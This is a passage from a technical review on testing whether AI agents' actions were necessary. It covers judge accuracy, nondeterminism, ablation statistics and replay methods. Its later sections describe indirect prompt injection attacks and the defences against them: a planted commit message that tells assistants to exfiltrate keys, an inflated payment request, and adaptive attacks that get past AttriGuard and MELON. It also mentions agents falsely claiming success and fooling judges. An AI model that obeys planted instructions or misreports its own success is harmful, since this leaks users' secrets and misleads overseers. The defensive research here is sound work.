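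Advani measured the judges' performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to be a failure than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when it didn't see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 when it did. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's full task specification, but none exceeded 0.63 with it. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. In an ablated run, a dummy confirmation can lead the agent to write a similar message.

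The result has limits because the judges were older models and Advani chose failures in which the agent sounded successful, which are harder to detect than most. Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence of whether judges can recognise a completed task, because all 200 runs in that test had failed. The score measures only how well judges separated false claims of success from admitted failures. A judge that correctly rated all 200 runs as certain failures would have scored 0.5.

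Judges do better in some other settings. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge on each of four sets of phone tasks was right about 88% to 95% of the time. Some judges rejected successful runs because the change was not visible on the screen or because they applied overly strict criteria. In an ablation test, rejecting a successful rerun would make an unnecessary action look necessary, and believing a false claim of success would have the opposite effect.

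A checker that reads the final state ignores what the agent claims. BFCL's checker, for example, compares the simulated services after the agent's run with their state after a reference solution. It can still be wrong about necessity in several ways:

- It does not compare the file system's current folder. If the user asked the agent to switch folders and the tester removes that command, the run can still pass, and the command looks unnecessary.
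- It requires every result from the reference solution's calls to appear in the agent's run. If the tester removes one of those reads, the run can fail even though the agent found the information elsewhere, and the read looks necessary.
- It ignores extra calls that leave the final state unchanged. An agent could replace a removed read with a riskier action and still pass.

Kovalenko and Redchych address the last problem by replaying every logged call and recording the state after each one. They then apply fixed rules to count extra calls, duplicate writes and unrequested destructive calls. Under the official rules, the leading model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, succeeded on 77.0% of the basic conversations. Its score fell by 14.5 points when they also rejected runs with unrequested destructive calls or duplicate writes. In a necessity test, the tester could use the same record to check whether the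 agent completed the task by a worse route after an action was removed.

*CAREFUL-Bench* scores runs without a language model, but people and models first had to decide which functions were destructive. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls under one annotator's labels and 201 under the final labels, though the ranking of the models barely changed. Writing a checker's rules takes judgement, but people can inspect those rules and apply them consistently to both runs.

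State checks are particularly useful for side effects, which LLM judges often miss. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language models judged 292 runs by web agents. Their F1 was 84–90% for detecting needless repetition but only 27–34% for unintended side effects. The judges saw the steps and the final page as text, without screenshots, and only 19 runs had side effects, so the side-effect figure is uncertain.

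A tester can also let the judge inspect the environment. In one prompt from *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge is told that an agent claims to have finished and that it must verify the current state with tools before answering. This helps when the task has no checker, although the judge still chooses what to inspect.

For the repository assistant, a program can check whether the report is on disk, whether the mock server received a copy, and whether any other files changed. The judge then only has to decide whether the report identifies the risky commits. It can do this by comparing the report with the diffs, without seeing the agent's closing message.

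## Repeating runs to separate the action's effect from chance

Even a perfect checker shows only how one run ended. If the agent fails after a tester removes an action, the removal may have caused the failure, or the agent might have failed anyway. To tell which, the tester has to run the task several times with the action and several times without it.

### Why an agent acts differently on the same input

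A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of option i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of option i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a customer-support agent with four options, treating each as a single token:

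| Option | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent escalates about one in five of the cases it would usually look up. It then reads a different result, which also changes its later choices.

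Output from hosted models varies even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the token with the highest score and should therefore give the same output every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

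The cause is rounding. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds after each addition, the order affects the total. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this variation is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

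When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a test workload from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar change. The software it describes can also repeat runs above temperature zero if the user sets a seed. Both remedies are for people who run the model themselves.

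Repeatable output makes a test easier to check, but one pair of runs still isn't enough. Removing an action changes the text the model reads, which can change close decisions later on that have nothing to do with the action. The run without the action therefore shows only one way the task might go.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how a small difference early in a run can change the outcome. The study collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

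Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can also change the agent under test. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0. Testers should therefore use the temperature at which the agent will run in practice.

Some agents' scores vary much more between runs than others'. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, a Qwen model matched Claude Opus's best score of 0.80 in only one of three runs. A Doubao model scored 0.10 every time.

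### How one pair of runs misleads

Let p₁ be the agent's success rate with an action and p₀ its success rate without it. The effect of the action is

effect = p₁ − p₀.

Suppose the repository assistant completes its task 80% of the time whether or not it fetches a list of contributors. The fetch has no effect on the success rate, but a single run without it has a 20% chance of failing, which would wrongly make the fetch look necessary. Now suppose that removing the diff reads cuts the success rate from 80% to 30%. A single run without them still has a 30% chance of succeeding, which would make the diff reads look unnecessary.

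An obvious remedy is to do five ablated runs and go with the majority. This helps in both of these cases, but not always:

| Success with → without the action | Wrong verdict from one ablated run | Wrong verdict from a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% → 80% | 20% | 6% |
| 80% → 30% | 30% | 16% |
| 95% → 60% | 60% | 68% |

In the last row, removing the action lowers the success rate substantially, but the agent still succeeds in more than half of the runs without it. Adding runs would make a majority vote more likely to give the wrong answer, so the tester has to compare the success rates with and without the action rather than check which result is more common without it.

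The original run is also poor evidence of how often the agent succeeds with the action, because testers usually choose a run that succeeded, and it may have succeeded by luck. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs by teams of agents and repeated each three times without changes, at temperature zero. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks had at least one failure. If a tester had removed a useless action from each of these runs and rerun each task once, about half of the reruns would have failed, making the action look necessary.

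Failed runs can also succeed by chance when repeated. When Luan and colleagues restarted their 536 failed runs without guidance, 6.9% succeeded within three attempts. Feedback on the failed answer did not help. Asking the agents to reflect on the answer repaired 4.3% of the runs, and using a separate critic repaired 3.7%.

One of the lucky successes came from a question about how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never found the data, but in an unguided rerun they answered 30%, saying they had relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer. In a necessity test, a guess like this would make a search for the data look unnecessary.

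Repeated runs of the same task often give different results. With one setup in the coding study, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times. For the 37.4% of tasks it solved in some attempts but not all, a single run could have shown either success or failure.

### What a series of successes can rule out

Suppose the tester does five ablated runs and all five succeed. If f is the true failure rate without the action, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper limit on f, at 95% confidence, is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

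f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five runs, this gives 45%, so an agent that fails almost half the time without the action could still succeed five times in a row.

| Ablated runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure loosens the limit considerably. If one of the 59 runs fails, the upper limit rises from 5% to about 8%.

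The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and happen under the same conditions. It does not correct a faulty test. For example, with the lax mock server described earlier, all 59 runs without the login would succeed.

The limit also applies to the failure rate without the action, not to the action's effect. An agent that fails 20% of the time with the action would almost never succeed in 59 straight runs without it, even if the action contributed nothing. For such an agent, the tester has to compare runs with the action to runs without it.

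### Testing against a tolerance

Suppose the agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs with the action and 16 of 20 without it. The measured effect is zero, and an ordinary significance test would find no difference. But the action could still matter a good deal. For groups of n₁ and n₀ runs, an approximate upper limit on the effect, at 95% confidence, is

p₁ − p₀ + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀),

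where p₁ and p₀ are now the measured success rates. Here the limit is 21 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with an action that prevents one failure in every five runs.

To call an action unnecessary, the tester should decide in advance how large a loss of success is acceptable. Call this tolerance δ. There are then three possible verdicts:

- **Unnecessary:** the upper limit on the effect is below δ.
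- **Necessary:** the lower limit on the effect is above δ.
- **Undecided:** anything else.

Statisticians call the test for the "unnecessary" verdict a non-inferiority test. With a tolerance of 10 points, the 40 runs above leave the question undecided. If the agent instead succeeded in 160 of 200 runs in each group, the upper limit would be 6.6 points, and the tester could call the action unnecessary.

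If the action really has no effect, the number of runs each group needs for an 80% chance of reaching that verdict is roughly

n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / δ².

For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, this is about 200 runs per group with a tolerance of 10 points and 50 with a tolerance of 20. More reliable agents need far fewer runs. One that succeeds 95% of the time needs about 60 per group for a 10-point tolerance. These formulas are approximations, and they become inaccurate when nearly every run succeeds or the groups are very small. For example, with five successes out of five in both groups, the formula for the upper limit gives exactly zero. Such cases require an exact method.

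Small groups of runs are also weak evidence that an action is necessary. Suppose all five runs with the action succeed and only two of five without it do. Even if the action made no difference, three failures among ten runs would all fall in the runs without it one time in twelve.

The right tolerance depends on the benefit of removing the action and the harm a failure would do. A team might accept a loss of several points to keep an agent away from its secret keys, but hardly any loss from removing a check before a payment.

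Regression testing, which looks for new faults after a change to software, has the same problem. For agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) replaces pass and fail with three verdicts and allots 100 trials per scenario to detect a drop of ten points.

A tester who wants to remove an instruction or a tool altogether can spread the runs over many tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point difference on their 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs of the whole set for each version of the agent. Spreading the runs this way measures only the average effect, which would hide the mixed results of the contact check described earlier.

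Testing many actions also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 40 actions that have no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect, about two actions will appear to matter. The tester can retest the actions that appear to matter with new runs, or require stronger evidence from the start.

### Control runs from the same step

If the runs without the action start from the middle of a recorded run, the runs with the action must start from the same point. Otherwise the restart could account for part of the difference in results. ReplayRCA (October 2026), the repair benchmark described earlier, has a good design for this.

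Canale and Soulis let the agent continue five times after the replacement action and five times after its own original action, restoring and verifying the same state for both. If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

causal repair = average Y with the replacement − average Y with the original action.

The control runs measure how often the agent would have succeeded anyway, including by luck or because of the restart. Canale and Soulis also tried to limit such successes when they chose which failed runs to use. They kept a task only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts. They then replayed each failed run five times from its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and dropped the run if more than one replay succeeded. In the 62 runs they kept, an average of 3.5% of these replays had succeeded.

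Restarting the same 62 runs from a random step, again with the agent's own action, led to success in 27.7% of the continuations. A tester who had no control runs would have attributed all of these successes to whatever they had changed. When control runs were included, the measured effect of changing nothing was −0.6 points, close to the true value of zero.

The increase from 3.5% to 27.7% probably has two causes. Restarting from a different step changes which decisions the agent makes again. The 3.5% is also likely too low, because the researchers selected the runs using the same five replays. A few failures can be misleading, as the researchers saw when they tried a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. Three of its runs met the requirement of at least two failures in three attempts, but when the researchers replayed each run five times, the agent succeeded three, four and four times.

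The control has to start from the same step as the change. In one failed run about compensation for late deliveries, the agent sent an incomplete email at step 43. The control runs gave these results:

| Control runs started from | Successes |
|---|---|
| Step 34 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42, a refund | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43, the incomplete email | 1 of 5 |

Three of the five runs restarted at step 42 succeeded, perhaps because the agent could write the email again. But it could also do so in the five runs restarted at step 34, which all failed. With so few runs, some of the variation is surely chance. One model proposed a different refund at step 42, and all five continuations from it failed. Their success rate was 60 percentage points lower than that of the control restarted at the same step, but the change would have appeared to make no difference if compared with the control from step 34.

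Controls can also change how models rank. Claude Fable 5.1's replacements led to success in 47.7% of continuations and Claude Opus 5.5's in 45.5%. Subtracting the control runs' success rates put Opus ahead, with 42.9 points to Fable's 36.1. Neither ranking is reliable, because no difference between the 13 models was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

ReplayRCA measures repairs of failed runs, whereas a necessity test normally starts from a successful run. The test can use the same restoration checks, repeated continuations and control at the same step, but it reverses the subtraction, so an action's effect is the success rate of the control runs minus that of the ablated runs. The tester also needs tasks on which the control runs usually succeed. For a separate experiment on successful runs, Canale and Soulis kept only those in which at least four of five replays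 succeeded. After such a selection, the tester should do new control runs, because some of the selected runs will have met the threshold by chance.

Five continuations are too few to judge whether one action was necessary. ReplayRCA averages its scores over 62 runs, and its uncertainty is still about ten points either way. Its task is also statistically easier, because a successful repair raises a success rate that starts near zero, which is noticeable after few runs. Showing that an action was unnecessary takes many more runs, because the tester has to rule out a drop in the success rate when the action is removed.

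Control runs can also show how much of a published effect might be chance. *Bridge Evidence*, which deleted search results one at a time, compared each new run with a single original and concluded that about 36% of the documents helped the agent despite looking useless on their own. But deleting a document raised the answer score by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Random variation would also produce a wide spread of changes averaging near zero. That variation may have been small, since the runs used temperature zero and identical hardware, but repeating them with nothing deleted would measure it. Mahale recommends never reporting an effect smaller than the differences between unchanged replays.

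### Redrawing one step

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's method for finding the step that caused a bad outcome, replaces a step with a new choice by the same model instead of removing it. For each step, the method does the following:

1. Keep all earlier actions as recorded.
2. Let the model choose the action at this step again.
3. Let the agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate the share of bad outcomes.
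5. Compare that share with the recorded outcome, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Suppose the repository assistant always reads the key file but copies the keys into its report only half the time, and it copied them in the recorded run. It decides whether to copy them when it writes the report, its fourth action. If the tester redraws the first action, the log read, the agent also remakes every later decision, including this one. The keys then appear in only half of the new reports, so the log read seems to have a large effect, although it had nothing to do with the leak. Redrawing the diff reads gives the same result. Redrawing the upload changes nothing because the report already contains the keys.

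Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here, that step is writing the report. After it, a new choice no longer prevents the bad outcome.

In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the second of three steps decided the outcome, and the method correctly identified it. The demonstrations used mock tools. A separate method in the same paper deals with failures that two steps cause together.

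The rule also depends on the number of reruns, because a small effect at a late step becomes clear only with enough of them. In Mahale's earlier example, a retrieval and a later tool call each decide half of the outcome. The example shows both this dependence and why the size of an effect cannot identify the cause. The full version also has two steps that don't influence anything. The table gives the average change in the outcome when the model redraws each step, calculated in three ways. The middle column uses the same kind of control as ReplayRCA.

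| Redrawn step | Compared with the recorded run | Compared with control runs from the same step | Reusing the recorded random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When reruns are compared with the recorded run, each irrelevant step shows exactly the same effect as the relevant step after it. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the example, so no number of reruns would distinguish the two steps. Control runs from the same step solve this problem. The agent makes the later decisions again in both the control runs and the runs without the action, so the luck in those decisions cancels out on average. A necessity test with such controls therefore doesn't need the latest-step rule.

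Mahale's own solution is to reuse the recorded run's random draws for all later steps, so that an irrelevant step has an effect of exactly zero. But a relevant step can also have zero effect, as the retrieval does in the one run in ten where the tool call did the opposite of the retrieval and the two halves of the outcome cancel.

Reusing random draws is difficult with a real language model, because the same draw can select a different token once the texts differ. In simulations where two sets of token probabilities differed by 18%, reusing the draw selected the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on vocabulary size and the shape of the probabilities. Another way of pairing the draws selected the same token 82% of the time in every case, but it needs the full probabilities from both runs, which hosted services seldom provide.

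In 60 runs of the example, Shah's rule always picked the tool call, while the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of them when draws were reused. Mahale considers both answers defensible because the outcome became fixed at the tool call, but the retrieval made the most difference to it.

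## Rerunning the agent to detect actions caused by an attacker

An agent can also take an unneeded action because someone planted instructions in a web page, file or tool result that it reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Suppose an attacker adds a commit message to the repository telling AI assistants to send the key file to an outside address. The user asked only for a local summary, but the agent reads the message with the rest of the log and may obey it.

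Rerunning the task without sending the key file would show that sending it was unnecessary. But the same test would also show that opening the README file was unnecessary, so finding an action unnecessary does not show that an attacker caused it. The test also has to finish before the key file leaves the machine. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that needs only recorded traces, but such a detector can find an attack only after it has happened.

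An attack can also work through an action that the task needs. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for building injection tests, describes an agent that has to ask the user's friends to pay their share of a dinner. Planted text makes it request $300 from Jamie instead of $31. If a tester removes the request, the task fails because Jamie is never asked to pay, so the request looks necessary.

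Defences against injection remove or weaken a suspected influence on the agent, instead of changing the action itself, and check whether the agent still proposes the same call. The agent doesn't have to execute anything or finish the task in the rerun.

### AttriGuard

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a tool call as "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far. It describes a call as "observation-driven" if the agent would propose it only when retrieved text has more influence than the task warrants. Retrieved text may supply facts, such as commit identifiers, but should not add goals.

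Let p be the probability that the agent proposes a call after reading the retrieved text, and p₀ the probability if the text could supply only facts. Then

control effect = log p − log p₀.

If the agent would send the key file 90% of the time with the original text and 3% of the time with facts alone, the control effect is log 30, or about 3.4. If it would open the diffs 95% and 90% of the time, the effect is only 0.05. Hosted models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call survives a single rerun:

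1. The agent proposes its next calls as usual, and AttriGuard holds them back.
2. A second model rewrites the latest tool results to make them less commanding.
3. The agent receives the user's request, its own past actions unchanged and the rewritten results, and proposes its next calls again.
4. AttriGuard looks for each original call among the new ones.
5. It executes the calls that survive. For the others, it returns an empty result with a warning to keep to the user's task.

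Keeping the past actions fixed prevents the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons. The rewriting can make three changes, shown here for the repository assistant:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turn structured data into sentences | {"file": ".env", "to": "X"} | The file is .env and the recipient is X |
| Turn commands into reports | You must upload the keys | The text says that the keys should be uploaded |
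| Weaken claims of necessity | The review cannot finish without an upload | The text claims that an upload is relevant to the review |

By default, AttriGuard makes the first two changes. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, making only the first change let 12.2% of attacks succeed, while making both stopped them all. When there was no attack, the agent completed 76.5% of tasks with only the first change and 70.6% with both. These percentages are consistent with a set of just 34 tasks, in which case the difference would be two tasks.

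An agent that worked only from the rewritten text would also resist the attacks, but it completed fewer tasks because rewriting can lose details. AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the check, so the calls it executes are still based on the original text.

AttriGuard first looks in the rerun for a call to the same function as the original call. If there is none, it blocks the original call. If there is one with the same arguments, apart from formatting, it allows the original call. If only the arguments differ, it uses a language model to check whether the original call is still consistent with the user's request, given the alternatives from the rerun.

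### MELON

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retrieved text and hides the user's request instead. In the rerun, the agent receives all the tool results so far with a neutral prompt, such as "Summarize the provided content. If there are any instructions, execute them." If it still proposes to send the key file, the retrieved text must have prompted the call. A call that persists in the rerun therefore suggests an attack in MELON, whereas in AttriGuard it suggests that the call is legitimate.

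The agent in the rerun has no other task, so it may obey a planted instruction several steps before the original agent does. MELON therefore stores every call from the reruns and compares each new call with all of them. It turns the calls into short descriptions and compares their embeddings. If φ(c) is the embedding vector of the pending call and φ(h) that of a stored one, MELON raises an alarm when

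cos(φ(c), φ(h)) > 0.8.

For some functions it ignores certain arguments. With emails, for example, it compares the recipients but not the messages. After an alarm, MELON stops the whole run, while AttriGuard blocks one call and lets the agent continue.

### Results against fixed and adaptive attacks

He and colleagues compared the two defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The table shows averages across four standard attacks, except for the times, which come from one of the four.

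| Agent's model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 11 |
| | MELON | 54.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 17 |
| | AttriGuard | 67.4% | 52.3% | 0% | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 47.7% | 15.5% | 14 |
| | MELON | 54.4% | 45.5% | 10.5% | 29 |
| | AttriGuard | 54.4% | 48.0% | 0% | 41 |

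AttriGuard took about three times as long as the undefended agent. On Llama, it also doubled the agent's tokens, excluding the second model's tokens. Surprisingly, Gemini completed more tasks with AttriGuard when there was no attack, although blocking calls should not help with a harmless task. AttriGuard also includes an instruction for the agent to make all independent calls in the same step, which may have helped, or the gain may be partly chance.

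MELON's results vary between studies. When MELON defended Llama 3.3 70B against the same type of attack, Zhu and colleagues found that 0.8% of attempts succeeded, while He and colleagues later found 15.2%. The undefended agent was also much more vulnerable in the later study (22.1% compared with 6.2%), so the test conditions must have differed.

Attackers who can adjust their text to the defence are harder to stop. He et al. gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With Gemini, it succeeded in 50 cases against MELON and four against AttriGuard. With Llama, it succeeded in six against AttriGuard. In every success against AttriGuard, the attacker's goal could pass for a reasonable part of the user's task.

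Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested MELON, but not AttriGuard, with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and adaptive attacks on three benchmarks that are more realistic. MELON cut the attack success rate from 44–50% to 26–35%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack by 8 to 17 percentage points. The researchers counted an attack as successful once the agent requested the harmful call, even if the call never ran. This could understate the benefit of a defence that blocks calls after the agent requests them.

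### ActGuard

AttriGuard and MELON can detect that retrieved text caused a call, but they can't identify which passage was responsible. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks for that passage. At each step, the agent also predicts one to three tools it might use next. If its next call uses a different tool, ActGuard finds the five passages in earlier tool results that are most relevant to the call and hides them one at a time.

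Let f be the tool in the pending call and g the most probable of the predicted tools. Write L(f) for the log probability of f's name, divided by its number of tokens, and L₋ₛ(f) for the same quantity with passage s hidden. The influence of the passage is

Δ(s) = [L(f) − L₋ₛ(f)] − [L(g) − L₋ₛ(g)].

Suppose each tool's name is one token, and hiding the planted commit message lowers the probability of an upload from 60% to 6% and raises the probability of writing the report from 20% to 80%. The score is then log 10 + log 4, or about 3.7. ActGuard sends any passage with a score above zero to a verifier.

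The score uses probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which call the agent happens to propose in a rerun. But the probabilities come from a small local model, and a passage may affect that model differently than it affects the agent's own model.

A call to an expected tool can still contain a harmful argument, as in the $300 request. When the tool matches the prediction, ActGuard skips the score and searches earlier results to find where the call's arguments, such as an address or a command, came from. Removing this search raised the share of successful attacks from 3.0% to 24.5% in one set of tests.

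The verifier is a language model that checks the selected passages for injections, so the final decision is a static judgement. ActGuard hides only the passages in which the verifier confirms an injection, and the agent then proposes a new action.

| Method | What changes | What counts as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | Retrieved text becomes less commanding | The call disappears |
| MELON | A neutral prompt replaces the user's request | The call persists |
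| ActGuard, unexpected tool | One passage disappears | The tool loses probability relative to the expected one |

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested ActGuard on *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which every task requires the agent to adapt its plan and follow helpful instructions in retrieved text. With GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51.1% to 2.1%, and the agent completed more tasks under attack. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced the attack success rate from 5.4% to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 70% to 60%. The study does not compare ActGuard with AttriGuard or MELON.

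### Legitimate actions that depend on retrieved text

Li and colleagues point out that most instructions in retrieved text are harmless and many are useful, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. If AttriGuard's rewriting makes the agent overlook that request, the agent doesn't log in during the rerun, so AttriGuard blocks the original login. AgentDojo seldom tests for this mistake, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds.

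*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) describes an experiment that moved a required value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The measured influence moved with it, although the action, its intended effect and the user's permission stayed the same. This is a particular problem for *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which treats a passage as suspicious if it supports a risky call more strongly than the user's request does. If the user asks the repository assistant to upload its report to the address in the README, the README should strongly influence the call. A defender therefore still needs to check permission separately, as SkillScope does.

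Permission also depends on who wrote the text. Wang, Xiang and colleagues note that an agent may take the amount of a payment from a bill, but not from an unrelated email. Keeping unnecessary text from the agent would not prevent every attack, because 94 of their 183 attacks were in text that the task required.

Sometimes the user asks the agent to obey the text, for example by completing a to-do list on a web page. MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 tasks when there was no attack, and all nine involved such requests. Zhu et al. consider these cases real security risks, although no attacker caused the actions. He et al. exclude such complete delegation from their tests. If an attacker can edit the list, measuring the list's influence cannot separate the attacker's items from the genuine ones, because the user told the agent to follow them all.

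### Random differences and loose matching

The agent may propose different calls in the rerun by chance, which causes opposite errors in the two methods. AttriGuard wrongly flags a legitimate call that happens to disappear, while MELON misses a harmful call that happens not to recur.

Long tasks make false positives more likely. If each legitimate call had a 2% chance of disappearing in the rerun, independently of the others, an 18-call task would have a 30% chance of having at least one call wrongly blocked. AgentDojo's travel tasks need up to 18 calls, and Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20% fewer of them with AttriGuard. He et al. attribute this to the model's unstable choices over long tasks, and suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

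A call can also seem to disappear when the agent has only postponed it to a later step, so AttriGuard tells the agent to make independent calls together.

The matching rule has to tolerate harmless changes without missing harmful ones. If AttriGuard matched calls by function name alone, it would allow the $300 request because the rerun also contains a request to Jamie, but for $31. Requiring identical arguments would block the $300 request, but it would also block an email that the agent had merely reworded. In MELON, loose matching causes false alarms instead, because two emails to the same person count as the same call even if one is the reply that the user wanted.

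Zhu and colleagues found that changing MELON's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made little difference. Comparing the agent's accompanying text as well as its tool calls had a much larger effect. The attack success rate rose from 1.0% to 17.3%, because the text differed even when the calls matched. But comparing only tool calls misses harm done through the agent's written answer, which accounted for 48 of the 66 missed attacks they examined. AttriGuard does not cover such attacks either.

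### Hostile skills and tools

AttriGuard, MELON and ActGuard assume that the attacker controls only text that the agent retrieves. They check a tool call before it runs, so they cannot show what a hostile tool's code does afterwards.

SkillScope also considers malicious publishers, who may write a skill's instructions and scripts and misstate its purpose. SkillScope's sandboxed runs can record the code's harmful actions, but only those that occur under the test's conditions. The same skill may behave differently with another request, another user's files or another version of a service. If the test never triggers the harmful action, repeating it under the same conditions won't give the tester an action to remove.

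Wu and colleagues therefore exclude behaviour that neither appears in the files they inspect nor occurs during a rerun, such as an attack through an unknown flaw in a software package. They do not present SkillScope as a general malware detector. For these cases they recommend stronger sandboxes, checks on the packages a skill uses, and limits on what the agent can do and send. These limits apply during real use, so they can stop a harmful action that no test triggered.

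## How often each approach is wrong

SkillScope provides the most direct comparison of reruns with a static judge. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 skills, half of which had at least one over-privileged action. They ran SkillScope on all 200, then replaced one part of it at a time and ran it again. In one variant, a static judge decided whether each action was necessary, without seeing any trace or output.

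A false positive is a benign skill that the system flagged, and a false negative is an over-privileged skill that it missed. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Version | False positives per 100 benign skills | False negatives per 100 over-privileged skills | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SkillScope, with reruns | 6 (3–12) | 5 (2–11) | 94.5% |
| Static judge instead of reruns | 25 (18–34) | 18 (12–27) | 79.2% |
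| Reruns, but requests based only on the skill's description | 9 (5–16) | 24 (17–33) | 82.2% |
| A model reads the raw files instead of using the graph | 25 (18–34) | 27 (19–36) | 73.7% |

Replacing the reruns with a static judge added 19 false positives and 13 false negatives. Assuming the two versions' errors are independent, the 95% intervals for these increases are about 9 to 29 for false positives and 4 to 22 for false negatives, so the choice of skills is unlikely to explain the increases.

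But the gap probably overstates what an ablated run adds to a recorded one, because this static judge had no trace to read, while most of those described earlier did. An ordinary run already shows whether the agent takes the action and where it sends the data. To isolate the value of the ablated run, a tester would need a fifth version in which the judge reads only the original trace.

The static judge was also a fairly weak baseline. Skill Scanner, a security tool from Cisco, made 26 false positives and 19 false negatives on the same skills, almost the same as the static judge. MalSkills, a detector of malicious skills, made only 12 false positives and 14 false negatives, although its developers built it for a different purpose.

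When the model wrote the test requests from the skill's description alone, SkillScope's reruns missed more over-privileged skills than the static judge did, 24 compared with 18. An action that no request triggers never gets a rerun, but a static judge can still flag it from the files. SkillScope's false positives stayed low, at nine. In this benchmark, reruns cleared harmless actions well whatever the requests, but they reliably found harmful ones only when the requests were designed to trigger them.

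### One action under one request

Scores for whole skills miss some mistakes, because a skill counts as correctly flagged even if SkillScope flagged the wrong action in it. SkillScope wrongly flagged 21 actions. At least six were in the six benign skills it flagged, so up to 15 could have been in skills with a real problem elsewhere.

Each single case pairs one action with one request. Across these cases, the GPT-5.1 counts reported earlier give a false-positive rate of 14.3% (33 of 230, 95% interval 10–20%) and a false-negative rate of 6.9% (35 of 507, 95% interval 5–9%). The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals because many cases come from the same skill and are likely to go wrong together. Wu and colleagues don't give such counts for the static judge, so the two approaches can be compared directly only on whole skills.

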